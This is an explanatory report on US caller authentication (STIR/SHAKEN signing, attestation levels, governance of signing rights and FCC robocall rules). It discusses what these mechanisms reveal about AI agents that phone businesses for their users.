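# What caller authentication teaches about verifying AI agents that contact people

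## Caller ID, spoofing and the question of who is contacting you

Caller ID is the telephone feature that shows people a number, and sometimes a name, before they answer a call. For most of its history, nobody checked that the number was genuine. Since June 2021, US phone companies have had to sign calls cryptographically on the internet-based parts of their networks, so that the company delivering a call can check which company vouched for the number. The standards for this are together called STIR/SHAKEN, and the United States has the largest deployment of them. AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that acts for someone with some independence, now phone and write to people who can't easily tell who is behind the contact. The US experience with signing calls is relevant to this newer problem.

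Signing was meant to fix an old weakness. To set up a call, one phone company's equipment sends the next a signaling message that includes the caller's number. Older networks use a protocol called Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), which dates from the 1970s, and internet-based networks use the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). Neither has a built-in check that the number is genuine. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to an assumption that only trusted carriers would ever handle calls. That assumption was reasonable while a few large companies ran the network and each knew which wire a call had come in on.

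Internet calling made caller ID easy to fake, because Voice over Internet Protocol (VoIP) software lets a caller with little skill or money choose the number that the other person sees. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), described the history in its 2020 order making call signing compulsory, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Implementation of TRACED Act*. A limited number of carriers that trusted one another had given way to many companies putting calls on the network, which brought consumers more competition and gave fraudsters new ways in. Unanswered calls also cost nothing, as Altwlkany and colleagues point out, so someone who dials a million numbers pays only for the calls that people answer.

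Caller ID spoofing means showing the recipient a number other than the one the call comes from. Much of it is harmless, as when a doctor phones a patient from a personal mobile but displays the office number, or a company displays a toll-free number for calling back. US law forbids spoofing only when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. A rule requiring the displayed number to match the line would therefore prohibit the doctor's call as well as a fraudster's. It is more useful to know whether the caller has a right to the number, but that depends on dealings between the caller and a phone company and can't be determined from the call alone.

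Spoofing overlaps with robocalls, which are calls that use an autodialer or a prerecorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls are legal, and some are welcome, such as a school's notice that it is closed for snow. Americans received an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, the highest level since 2019, and reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud. The FCC had earlier cited a survey that put a single year's losses from spoofing fraud at about $10.5 billion. The first loss figure counts what victims reported and the second extrapolates from a survey, so the difference between them does not show a decline.

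### One call and the companies that carry it

Suppose a call center outside the United States phones someone in Ohio on behalf of an American insurer and displays the insurer's Ohio number. The spoofing is legal because the insurer has agreed to it.

The call center buys its phone service from a local company, the originating provider, which puts the call on the network. This provider has a contract with the call center, bills it and may have checked its documents. It has no line of its own to Ohio, so it passes the call to a wholesale carrier, or intermediate provider, which neither originates nor delivers the call. There may be several intermediate providers in a row. The first company to take the call from a foreign provider at facilities in the United States is the gateway provider. It matters to regulators because the companies before it are abroad. Finally, the terminating provider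 delivers the call to the teacher's phone. Altwlkany and colleagues rightly call "terminating" a poor word for this. A call between two Americans needs no gateway provider, and if both use the same phone company, it may not need an intermediate provider either.

On an internet-based network, a SIP message called an INVITE travels along this chain. It has separate plain-text headers for the calling party, the called party and the route so far. Companies further down the chain can add their own headers.

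Each carrier that handles a call knows less about the caller than the one before it. The teacher's phone company knows which carrier gave it the call and which number the message contains. It has no dealings with the call center and may never have heard of the foreign company that provides the center's phone service. It can't tell the insurer's call from one made by a fraudster who has typed in the same Ohio number.

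American caller authentication deals with this by identifying phone companies and leaving it to them to identify callers. In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rule changes, the FCC argues that phone companies can vet one another more rigorously than they can vet the public because there are so few of them. It reports that its register held 10,872 voice service providers, the companies that start, carry or deliver calls, in April 2026, while the country had 471 million retail phone connections at the last count, in June 2024. Under this design, the teacher's phone company must rely on what another company says about the caller.

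### Signatures, keys and certificates

A digital signature is a piece of data that a sender computes from a message and a secret number called the private key. The signature matches only that message, so it becomes invalid if anyone changes a single digit or attaches it to a message with different contents.

The public key is mathematically paired with the private key. Its owner can share it freely because others can use it only to check signatures, not to make them, and deriving the private key from it would take an impractical amount of computing. If a signature passes the check, the recipient knows that the signer held the private key and that the message has not changed since it was signed.

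A public key does not identify its owner, so it is paired with a certificate, a small file in which a certification authority that both sides trust signs a statement that the key belongs to a particular company. STIR/SHAKEN certificates use the X.509 format, which websites also use for secure connections. A signed call includes the web address of the signing provider's certificate. The terminating provider, or its contractor, fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key it contains to verify the signature on the call.

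The signed item is a small token called a PASSporT, which holds the calling and called numbers, the time, and an attestation level. With the attestation level, the signing provider states how much it knows about its customer and the customer's right to the number. The token is sent in an extra header of the INVITE. Anyone who receives it can read it, and the signature protects it only against alteration, so the FCC's description of the process as encrypting this information is imprecise.

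A provider with a genuine certificate can sign a false statement, and the signature will still verify. The FCC therefore went too far in 2020 when it summed up a certificate as establishing that a provider is who it claims to be, that it has permission to sign, and that its claims about the caller's number "can thus be trusted". By May 2026 the agency was more guarded, writing that the framework rests on an expectation that providers will sign calls and attest to them properly.

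### The TRACED Act and the June 2021 mandate

Engineers had the standards ready before any law required them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, produced the STIR protocols, and two telecoms industry bodies wrote the SHAKEN specification for using them. In November 2018 the FCC's chairman wrote to the major phone companies urging them to have a system running by the end of 2019, and the following June the agency proposed requiring it if they did not.

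Persuasion got the largest companies to install the equipment but achieved little else. By the deadline, AT&T, Bandwidth, Charter, Comcast, Cox, T-Mobile and Verizon had all announced that their networks could support signing, but few signed calls passed between them. In December 2019, about 14% of the calls that reached Comcast's residential customers from other companies' networks had a signature that Comcast could verify. Verizon signed under half of its outbound traffic to one partner and under 5% to three others. Some other providers had made little or no progress. The incentives were weak because a company that pays to sign its calls gets little benefit until the receiving company checks the signatures, and most of the benefit goes to the receiving company's customers.

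In December 2019, Congress passed the Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence (TRACED) Act, which gave the FCC 18 months to make signing mandatory. The FCC's order, adopted on 31 March 2020, required originating and terminating providers to implement STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021 on the internet-based portions of their networks, the only portions where the header with the signature is preserved. Canada's regulator set a deadline of 30 November 2021.

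The FCC expected its mandate to make illegal spoofing less effective, help law enforcement find the culprits, and let phone companies spot spoofed calls before they reached subscribers. All three benefits depend on what companies and investigators can learn from a call. The mandate required companies to sign calls and check signatures, not to tell people who was calling. The agency had asked for comments in 2019 on whether to regulate what phones display.

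Altwlkany and colleagues write that the mechanisms "have, frankly, not been effective", citing robocall volumes. Those volumes reflect poorly on the policy, but they are only a rough measure of its effect because they include legal robocalls and calls from numbers the callers actually hold, and a signature stops neither.

### What "who is this?" asks

Some callers are now AI agents. In November 2026, Meta began letting paying US subscribers to Muse, its personal AI agent, have it phone American businesses, with plans starting at $20 a month (Keverenge, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, 2026). Muse had more than 10 million users by then (Сизов, *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США*, 2026), though only paying users can have it place calls. Meta also designed Muse to send emails, according to Reuters' *Meta Testing a 'Human Concierge' For Its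 New Personal AI Agent, Muse* (2026). British restaurants are having trouble managing automated booking requests, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026).

If such an agent phones a restaurant to move a diner's booking and the host asks who is calling, the question could mean any of seven things.

| Question | In the restaurant call | What a signature on the call supplies |
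|---|---|---|
| Which number? | The number on the host's screen | The number, with the signing provider's view of the caller's right to it |
| Which provider? | The phone company that put the call on the network | The name of the company that signed |
| Which person or company? | The diner, or the firm that runs the calling service | No name; at most, the provider's word that it knows its customer |
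| Human or software? | A synthetic voice, or someone in a call center | Nothing |
| Which AI model? | The model or models that conduct the conversation | Nothing |
| On whose instructions? | The diner's | Nothing |
| With what intent? | To move a booking | Nothing |

Even the information about the number and the provider needs careful interpretation. The originating provider usually signs the call, but a gateway provider may sign a call from abroad. In that case, the signature shows where the call entered the country, and the teacher's phone company in Ohio can't learn from it who runs the call center.

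Fraudsters exploit the gap between verifying a phone number and verifying an organization. In *BVI*, a proposal for letting organizations prove their identity on a call, Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman who gets a call from someone claiming to be on her bank's fraud team. They point out that a STIR/SHAKEN signature covers the phone number and its assignment, but the woman needs to know whether the caller is from her bank. An AI calling service widens the gap. The attestation level describes what the signing provider knows about its *direct* customer, which on the restaurant call would probably be the firm that runs the service. The provider could then honestly give the highest level without knowing who the diner is.

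It can be hard to tell whether a human or a machine is talking, which is one of the seven questions. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reported that Meta was testing a version in which Muse could hand a request to a call center worker, who then placed the call. One employee described a tester who learned only afterwards that a person had done the talking. How often this happened is unclear, but one call from the service could be made by a human and another by a machine, even for the same user, and nothing in the signature would show the difference. Pothapala and colleagues try to defend against the reverse case, among other attacks, in which a cloned voice speaks under a valid credential.

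The question of which AI model is calling may have more than one correct answer, because a single call can involve several models. Media OutReach Newswire's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026) describes CALL-E, a service launched in November 2026 by AI Rudder, a Singapore-based company that reports a total of more than 80 billion AI calls. A user's own agent, running in ChatGPT or Muse, hands the errand to CALL-E, which makes the call. A separate AI Rudder model is used only to detect when the other person is interrupting. A restaurant host who answers the call has no reason to care about these details, but they would matter a good deal to someone investigating why an agent agreed to a booking that nobody wanted.

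CALL-E also asks the user to approve the exact plan before each call. This is a sensible way to establish whose instructions the agent is following, but only for the user and AI Rudder. The restaurant can't see the approval, because the basic token that travels with a call has no field for it.

The legality of spoofing depends on the caller's intent, which a technical check cannot establish while the phone is ringing. The insurer's call center and a fraudster can send the same Ohio number to the same teacher. A signature is more useful after the call, because it identifies a company where an investigator can start. If that company originated the call, it should know who its customer was.

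## How a call is signed and what the signature proves

In an invented example, a clinic in Columbus, Ohio, phones a patient in Cleveland at ten in the morning on 1 December 2026 to confirm an appointment. The clinic displays its own number, which it got from its phone company. This is about the easiest case the signing system has to handle, so it is a good way to see how the parts fit together.

### Signing the call

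The clinic's INVITE arrives at its phone company unsigned, and the company first works out which customer sent it. Depending on the service, it may rely on a password or key stored in the clinic's phone system, on a fixed internet address or, for mobile phones, on credentials in the SIM card. Any of these identifies an account, which has a name, a postal address and a billing history. The phone number alone is often not enough to identify the customer. *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier*, a 2020 technical report from ATIS, one of the industry bodies behind SHAKEN, points out that one business may use many numbers, and that a business and the contractor that calls on its behalf may both display the same one.

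Next, the company checks whether this customer may use the number on display. Usually it settled this long before the call, when it assigned the number and recorded it in the clinic's account. From the two checks it picks an attestation level, here the highest, and builds the PASSporT:

```
{
  "alg": "ES256",
  "ppt": "shaken",
  "typ": "passport",
  "x5u": "https://cert.example.com/provider.cer"
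}
{
  "attest": "A",
  "dest": {"tn": ["12165550187"]},
  "iat": 1796137200,
  "orig": {"tn": "16145550142"},
  "origid": "7c1f0a52-3b9e-4d67-9a48-1e5d20b6c3f4"
}
```

The upper part describes the token and the lower part describes the call.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| alg | The signature method, here a common one based on elliptic curves |
| ppt | The variety of PASSporT; "shaken" means that the token includes attest and origid |
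| typ | The kind of token |
| x5u | The web address of the signing company's certificate |
| attest | The attestation level: A, B or C |
| dest | The number called, starting with the country code ("tn" is short for telephone number) |
| iat | "Issued at": the time, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| orig | The calling number |
| origid | A code that helps the signing company find where the call entered its network |

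The token has no field for the signing provider's name, although the FCC lists the name among the token's contents. The receiving company identifies the signer from the certificate, which contains a code belonging to that provider.

The origid field holds a code that means nothing to outsiders but helps the signing company find the customer or equipment behind a call that someone reports as illegal. ATIS recommended a lasting code for each customer whose choice of numbers the provider does not control, so that other phone companies could see when calls from hundreds of numbers have one source. *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information* (Wendt and Barnes, 2019), the IETF standard that defines the field, conflicts with this advice. To protect privacy, it recommends a new code for every call, which only the signing company can link to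 the others. A constant code could reveal that a group of callers use the same service or gateway.

To sign the token, the company encodes the two parts as strings of ordinary characters, computes a short digest of them, and signs the digest with its private key. It puts the encoded parts and the signature in the INVITE's Identity header, adds the certificate's address again, and sends the INVITE on. A contractor may do the computing, but the FCC requires the phone company itself to choose the attestation level, and the signature must use the phone company's own certificate, so that it identifies the company with the legal duty.

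The encoding makes the token safe to send through equipment that expects text, but it does not hide the contents, because any programmer can easily reverse it. A collection of tokens is therefore a readable record of who phoned whom and when. In *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission*, Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2025) object on these grounds to an industry scheme that copies PASSporTs into shared databases to get them past older networks.

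### Levels A, B and C

The levels, which depend on three conditions, come from ATIS/SIP Forum's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2022), the main technical standard for signing calls in the United States.

| Level | The signer put the call on the internet-based network | The signer has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify it | The signer has verified the customer's association with the number |
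|---|---|---|---|
| A, "full" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, "partial" | Yes | Yes | No |
| C, "gateway" | Usually not | No | No |

The clinic's call meets all three conditions. Its phone company put the call on the network, has a contract with the clinic and assigned the number, so it signs with an A. If one of the clinic's doctors phones the same patient through a personal mobile service and displays the clinic's number, the mobile company probably has no record linking the doctor to that number. It should then sign with a B, although the call is just as legitimate.

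Suppose an insurer hires a call center to phone its policyholders and display the insurer's number. The call center's phone company knows the call center, but another phone company assigned the number to the insurer. This is a case of what the industry calls the knowledge gap, in which the provider that signs a call does not know who the caller is or whether the caller may use the number. Without more evidence, the provider should sign the call with a B.

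The call center can provide that evidence with a letter from the company that assigned its numbers, naming the call center and listing the numbers it may use. The signing provider can load the list into a database but has to keep checking it, because numbers get reassigned. The company that assigned the numbers can also issue a delegate certificate, which serves a similar purpose and which software can verify. The call center presents this certificate to the signing provider. The provider could also call the number, give a code and ask the customer to repeat it. ATIS considers this method most suitable for numbers that reach one person.

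Some providers require only a contract in which the customer promises not to display numbers it isn't authorized to use. ATIS included such contracts among the possible methods in 2020, noting that individual numbers might not be checked. In one of its examples, a reseller, which buys phone service and sells it on, has a client whose number comes from another company. ATIS rates the call A or B, depending on how the provider enforces its terms. Two careful providers could therefore sign the same call at different levels without breaking the standard.

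The standard explicitly allows this. A note to the definition of level A, reproduced in ATIS's *Study of Full Attestation Alternatives for Enterprises and Business Entities* (2021), leaves it "up to service provider policy" what counts as a customer's "legitimate right" to display a number. The only sanction in the note is that a provider's reputation may depend on how rigorous it has been. That works if other companies track careless signers and treat their calls accordingly, but it does little to restrain a provider whose customers want level A attestation without having to provide paperwork.

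The FCC believes that some providers have read the clause too broadly, and in May 2026 it proposed to narrow it. Under the proposal, a provider could rely on having assigned the number itself or on a delegate certificate from a customer that also provides phone service. The agency asked for comments on whether to extend the certificate option to ordinary businesses. A general promise to use only authorized numbers would no longer be enough, but the FCC left open whether a contract listing the specific numbers should count.

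The requirement to identify the customer is also flexible. ATIS says the provider should ideally know the customer's name, address, tax number and credit history. But it accepts that a prepaid mobile account may be less closely tied to a real person, because the provider gets its money in advance and has less need to know who is paying.

The customer is also not always the caller. ATIS gives the example of a patient management platform that makes calls for doctors' offices. The platform's phone company can sign with an A if it knows the platform and assigned it the number, even if it doesn't know which office is behind a call. If the Columbus clinic had used such a platform, the patient's phone company could have received an equally valid A from a provider that had never heard of the clinic. The same is true of the restaurant call placed by an AI calling service.

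A call from abroad normally gets a C. When the call center outside the United States phones a teacher in Ohio for an American insurer, its phone company knows who it is but is outside the American signing system, and US equipment may be unable to verify any signature that company adds. The gateway provider signs the call instead, with its own certificate. It knows only which foreign network delivered the call, so ATIS advises gateway providers not to use A or B. The insurer's permission to display its number doesn't change the level. A fraudster who sends the same Ohio number through the same gateway also gets a C, so the level is poor evidence of either honesty or fraud.

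According to the FCC, the standard also permits a C when a provider can't meet the conditions for A or B, which could include a company that originates a call without properly knowing its own customer. But guidance from the Governance Authority, the industry body that decides which providers may sign calls, lists a C from an originating provider as an example of improper attestation. The FCC has asked whether it should adopt this stricter view. Until that is settled, a C could mean that the call came from abroad or that an American company did not find out who its customer was.

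### Checking the signature

The clinic's INVITE now travels to the patient's phone company. Carriers along the route are supposed to pass the Identity header on unchanged, but the header is lost if the call crosses an older network. *Authenticated Identity Management in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP)* (Peterson, Jennings and colleagues, 2018) describes what happens at the receiving end.

1. The terminating provider reads the calling number from the call's ordinary headers and converts it to a standard format.
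2. It fetches the certificate from the address in the Identity header, unless it already has a copy, and confirms that it trusts the authority that issued it.
3. It checks that the call's date is recent and that the certificate was valid at that time.
4. It checks the signature against the token, using the public key in the certificate and making sure that the numbers and time match those of the call.

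The provider takes the number from the ordinary headers because the patient's phone will normally display that number. If a fraudster attached a genuine token for the clinic's number to a call displaying a bank's number, the signature would still be valid for the token's contents, and a provider that checked only the signature would approve the call. Peterson and colleagues therefore forbid providers to treat the number in the token as the caller's without comparing it with the number in the headers.

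Copying is harder to rule out, because any carrier on the route can read the clinic's token and keep a copy, signature included. The token contains both phone numbers, so the copy will pass only on a call that displays the clinic's number and goes to this patient, which makes it useless for calling a million people. The token's timestamp limits the danger further. Peterson and colleagues recommend treating a token as fresh for at most sixty seconds, so a provider that follows them will accept a token issued at 10:00:00 if a fraudster reuses it at 10:00:40 but reject it at 10:02. The fraudster can't enter a later time, since any change to the token invalidates the signature.

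This leaves a window of up to a minute in which a second, fake call to the same patient could pass. A shorter limit would shrink the window but could reject genuine calls when two companies' clocks disagree or a call takes a long time to set up. Sixty seconds is a recommendation, and each provider sets its own limit.

A check can also fail for innocent reasons, such as when the certificate is unavailable or a carrier in the middle has rewritten the date. Peterson and colleagues define separate error codes for a certificate that the provider can't fetch, a certificate it doesn't trust, an invalid token and a stale date. They leave each company to decide what happens to the call, even when the signature is missing or wrong.

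In the SHAKEN design, the verification result goes to anti-spoofing software, which ATIS calls "call validation treatment" and which may come from an outside supplier. The attestation level is one of several inputs in deciding whether to block a call, label it or let it ring. A call with a verified A-level attestation can still be blocked or labeled as spam. In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC was still asking whether to prohibit companies from doing this.

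### What the patient's phone company now knows

If every check succeeds, the patient's phone company can be confident that nobody has altered the token. It can also be confident that the provider named in the certificate signed the token, as long as that provider has kept its private key safe. Finally, it knows that the calling number matches the one the provider signed.

The signature also helps anyone investigating an illegal call, because a provider can't easily deny having signed a token. Adei and colleagues point out a drawback for ordinary callers. If signed records leak, they are more convincing proof of who phoned whom than unsigned ones would be.

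The receiving company has to trust the signing provider for everything else. It checks the two phone numbers and the time against the call itself, but as Wendt and Barnes explain, the call contains nothing to check the attestation level or the origid against. An A looks the same and passes verification whether the provider gave it after checking a letter of authorization or gives it to every customer by default.

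The IETF's original approach relied more on the certificate. In an example by Peterson and colleagues, the signing company has a certificate for a block of a thousand phone numbers, and the receiving company checks that the certificate covers the caller's number. A SHAKEN certificate identifies the provider instead. Adei and colleagues write that the certificates bind providers to specific numbers or ranges, but this can't be right for American calls in general. Providers routinely have to sign B-level and C-level calls from numbers that they have not connected with the caller and may not have assigned, and those signatures are valid. The signer grades its own knowledge of the caller and the number, and the receiving company gets that grade in place of a certificate it can check against the number.

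The signature does not cover the caller's name either. A caller can put a name next to the number in the INVITE, but Peterson and colleagues exclude the name from the signing provider's check. Often the receiving company gets the name shown on the screen by looking up the number in a database. The token also does not cover the conversation.

Engineers are working on part of this gap. IETF's *VESPER Use Cases* (2025), a draft, describes a system for tying a phone number to a vetted business or individual, on the grounds that existing signatures do not fully validate who is claiming the right to use the number. The FCC described VESPER as still in development in May 2026. In July, Wendt and Barnes (2026) published a draft to replace their 2019 standard for the basic token. It removes a stray pair of quotation marks from the sample token and updates a reference, but adds no fields.

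## Who may sign calls and who loses that right

The company receiving a call can't check the attestation level, so it relies on someone else to keep careless and dishonest companies from signing. In the United States, the telecoms industry itself is mainly responsible for this.

### Getting permission to sign

The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, or STI-GA, makes the rules. The industry set it up in 2018 under ATIS. Phone companies fund it and have representatives on its board. Its chair comes from the cable company Charter and its vice chair from Microsoft. The Authority chooses a Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, to apply the rules.

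A provider that wants to sign calls first asks iconectiv for a Service Provider Code (SPC) token, which permits it to obtain certificates. It then presents the token to a certification authority, a company that iconectiv has approved, to get a certificate. Certificates expire, so the provider has to present its token again from time to time.

A provider that loses its certificate still has its private key and can keep signing calls with it. The Industry Traceback Group, which traces illegal calls to where they entered the network, told the FCC in January 2026 that a few providers had kept signing calls after their certificates were no longer valid. A receiving company would notice only if it checked for revoked certificates.

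To get a token, a provider must meet three conditions:

- It has a current Form 499-A, an annual report of its revenue, on file with the FCC.
- It has an Operating Company Number, an identifying code issued by the National Exchange Carrier Association.
- It appears in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database and has certified there that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or has a program against illegal robocalls.

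These are checks of paperwork. During the 2025 federal government shutdown, iconectiv had to stop admitting providers because the FCC databases it uses were offline or out of date. The STI-GA report for 2025 calls checking those databases the "full vetting process".

A company set up last month to carry scam calls could meet all three conditions. The FCC points out that none of them tests whether the provider is a legitimate business. The Authority's policy doesn't require iconectiv to find out who owns the company, whether its address is a real office, or whether its owners ran another company that the FCC has already shut out. The price is no obstacle either, since fees range from $450 a year for the smallest providers to $97,500 for the largest.

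In 2025, the Authority decided that foreign providers could take part if they signed only calls from US numbers. The foreign phone company that serves the American insurer's call center could therefore get its own token and sign the call itself, instead of leaving it to the gateway provider.

Certification authorities get little public scrutiny. According to STI-GA, there were 15 in 2025 until one closed that autumn, and no applicant passed its "rigorous review" that year. In April 2026, the FCC counted only 11 on iconectiv's list. FCC staff believe the number changed because companies left by choice, and the agency knows of no case in which STI-GA suspended or removed one. The FCC also notes that STI-GA has never published a written policy for selecting certification authorities, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how rigorous the review is.

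FCC staff have heard that some certification authorities issue a disproportionate share of the certificates used for improper attestations, meaning levels higher than the signer's knowledge justifies. The evidence so far is anecdotal, and the agency has asked for more. It is also concerned that a certification authority may be a phone company or share an owner with one, and so have a reason to be lenient. The conflict-of-interest policy the Authority published in August 2025 covers the Policy Administrator's ties to certification authorities and providers, but not ties between certification authorities and providers.

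### Why providers lose their tokens

More than 550 providers joined the system in 2025, up from a little over 100 the year before, bringing the total above 1,900. Most joined between June and September, after the FCC stopped letting providers sign calls with a contractor's certificate.

Nearly all the revocations that STI-GA reports for 2025 were for administrative failures. Iconectiv revoked the tokens of 99 providers that had not paid their fees, and 40 of them later paid and got their tokens back. It also revoked the tokens of another 99 providers that had not supplied the revenue data used to calculate the fees, and reinstated 20 of those by the end of the year.

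Another seven providers faced revocation after losing their place in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC had issued an order in December 2024 for the removal of more than 2,000 filings, but most of the companies on its list had no token to lose. The Authority and iconectiv found only 52 possible matches, and some of those companies had a second filing under an affiliate's name or quickly submitted a new one that complied. The Authority says it moved with "deliberate caution" to avoid revoking any token wrongly. This is a fair defense of the low number, since a mistake would stop a legitimate company from signing its customers' calls.

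The Authority's record on improper attestation is harder to defend. Its agreement with providers requires them to attest properly, and the Authority can revoke the token of a provider that breaks the agreement. But according to the FCC, the Authority has permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. Its other revocations followed FCC enforcement actions.

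The Authority replies that it contacted some providers after complaints about their attestations. They corrected the problem either before it revoked their tokens or afterwards, in which case it reinstated them. This approach works well for unpaid fees, because a late payment settles the debt. But when a provider stops giving false A's, that doesn't undo the calls it already signed, and a dishonest provider can send many calls before anyone complains. If it can keep its token by stopping when caught, it has little reason not to try giving false A's.

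The FCC thinks the Authority has been too forgiving and has relied too much on a formal complaint process. In May 2026 it proposed requiring the Authority to get information directly from the Industry Traceback Group and from companies that analyze call traffic. The Authority would also have to report its complaints, investigations and revocations to the FCC every quarter, so the agency could see how often complaints lead to a correction or to no action. The Authority had already begun meeting regularly with the Traceback Group in 2025.

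Providers have been able to appeal revocations to the FCC since 2021, and none has done so. So there is little sign of the wrongful revocations the Authority worries about, though this may be partly because the Authority is cautious.

### The Robocall Mitigation Database

The FCC itself runs the Robocall Mitigation Database, which opened in April 2021. All voice service providers must now file in it, whether or not they sign calls. Each filing describes the company and includes a plan for keeping illegal robocalls off its network. By July 2026 the database held more than 11,000 filings, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a notice of proposed changes.

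Removal from the database is a harsher penalty than losing a token. A provider without a token can't sign calls. If a provider is missing from the database, other providers may not accept calls directly from it, except emergency calls.

Providers have had little difficulty getting into the database. One company uploaded a tax document instead of its robocall plan, and another used the personal details of an unrelated person. FCC staff often find plans that contain almost no information. FCC rules in force since 5 February 2026 introduced fines for false filings and a channel for reporting bad ones. Providers must also confirm every year that their filings are correct.

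The FCC removed more than 1,400 filings between January 2025 and July 2026. Two orders in August 2025 removed 1,388 of them, all for missing information. As with tokens, most of the companies that lost their place had failed to complete their paperwork. The removals can still be useful, because a company that ignores repeated requests for a robocall plan may well be ignoring robocalls too. But this kind of check does little to stop a fraudster who fills in the forms properly.

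A removed company's owners can also return under another name. In 2023 the FCC linked the provider One Owl Telecom to two companies that had already received cease-and-desist letters. All three had the same staff, internet addresses and customers. The agency is now looking into whether some people add companies that don't yet operate to the database, so that a removed provider can start again under one of those names.

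The July notice suggests several ways to prevent this. Under one, a filing would not count until the FCC had accepted and published it. Staff could first check it against the addresses, phone numbers and owners of removed companies, and look for robocall plans copied from other filings. That would catch people who reuse their details, but not someone who pays a stranger to act as director.

The FCC also asked whether to require a letter of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment up to a set amount. The bank would have reason to investigate the company first, and the FCC could collect court-ordered penalties from the guarantee. Anyone returning under a new name would need a new letter. This would be harder to evade than a comparison of addresses, but it would also burden honest newcomers, and the FCC has asked whether to exempt companies that have operated for three years.

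In November 2026, 49 state and territorial attorneys general supported stricter entry checks. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Improve Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), they want the FCC to vet all of a provider's information before listing the provider in the database, and to require evidence that the provider is solvent. Providers would have to promise to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. The attorneys general also want the FCC to publish removed companies' past filings, which would help investigators recognize the same people when they return.

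### Knowing the customer and the provider upstream

The originating provider is responsible for vetting callers. FCC rules require it to take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from making illegal calls. This know-your-customer duty includes knowing who the customers are, but the rules don't specify what a provider must ask them.

Under the know-your-upstream-provider duty, providers must also know the companies that hand them calls. When the call center calls the teacher in Ohio, the gateway provider must know the foreign phone company, and the next carrier must know the gateway provider. Each must take reasonable steps to ensure that the company before it is not sending a high volume of illegal traffic. This duty, too, lets providers choose their method.

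In April 2026 the FCC considered specifying what the customer checks must include, in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). Before providing service, an originating provider would have to obtain a customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and a second phone number. High-volume customers would also have to state how they intend to use the service and which internet addresses their calls will come from. These checks are modeled on those that federal rules have long required of banks to guard against money laundering.

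The FCC had already tried a list of this kind on one company, Lingo Telecom. In 2024, after the agency found that Lingo had signed spoofed robocalls with the wrong attestation level, the company agreed to collect its customers' business registration records, proof of address and evidence of what they sell.

The FCC asked for comments on the identification requirements but did not formally propose them, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls them proposals. The agency did formally propose a penalty for each call that breaks the know-your-customer rule. It also asked whether to protect providers from liability if they use effective AI systems to vet customers.

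These checks would cover only the provider's direct customer, so on the restaurant call they would probably identify the AI calling service but not the diner. The FCC asked whether providers should collect more information from customers that use dialing platforms with weak vetting, but it has not proposed a rule on this.

The FCC went into more detail in May about how providers should vet one another. They would have to:

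- collect company records, financial details, and the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of the upstream provider;
- speak to one of its owners or managers, and check that its address is a real place of business;
- look for warning signs, such as payment in cryptocurrency or a website with fake staff photos;
- monitor its traffic, and refuse or end service if it is likely to send illegal calls.

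The duty would cover all illegal calls, not only high volumes of them. The same proposal would require the Governance Authority to make most of these checks before issuing a token, and to apply them to providers that already have one.

By early December 2026, the FCC had not finalized any of these proposals. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) lists four other major robocall rulemakings between late March and July, so the agency has several other proposals to work through. Even if it had adopted the May proposals in December, the upstream vetting rules would not take effect until about the end of 2027. The Authority would then have another six months to review existing token holders.

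In November, the FCC adopted final rules on a related matter, access to phone numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that VoIP providers will need new national security certifications to get US numbers directly. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, adds that the vote barred several Chinese telecom firms from direct access. But many VoIP providers get their numbers through resellers, so restricting direct access doesn't determine who ends up using the numbers.

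### Vetting by companies that earn money from calls

Numeracle, a company that sells identity checks for callers, argues that stricter rules won't be enough. In comments to the FCC, it said that originating carriers can't be trusted to vet their own customers because they are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle would benefit if outside firms did the vetting, but the FCC partly agrees with its reasoning. The agency believes that some providers skip even basic checks on the companies that send them calls because they want the revenue. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, went further, saying that some providers had "become complicit in illegal robocalling schemes", CyberScoop reported.

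The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other phone companies kept carrying scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco after repeated tracebacks had alerted them to the calls. More paperwork would have made little difference, because these companies already knew about the problem. The FCC finally removed SK Teleco from the database in June 2026, after the provider had failed to respond properly to 16 tracebacks.

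However, most phone companies earn money from calls, and illegal calls seem to be concentrated among a few of them. In an analysis by ZipDX, a conference-calling company, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls and 45 for 90%. This is one company's sample, and the concentration may partly reflect how unevenly all phone traffic is distributed. Still, it suggests that profit alone doesn't explain which providers let illegal calls through. A mobile company with monthly plans earns little from an extra call and may lose subscribers who are tired of scams. A small company that sells minutes in bulk to call centers has much more to gain from not questioning its customers.

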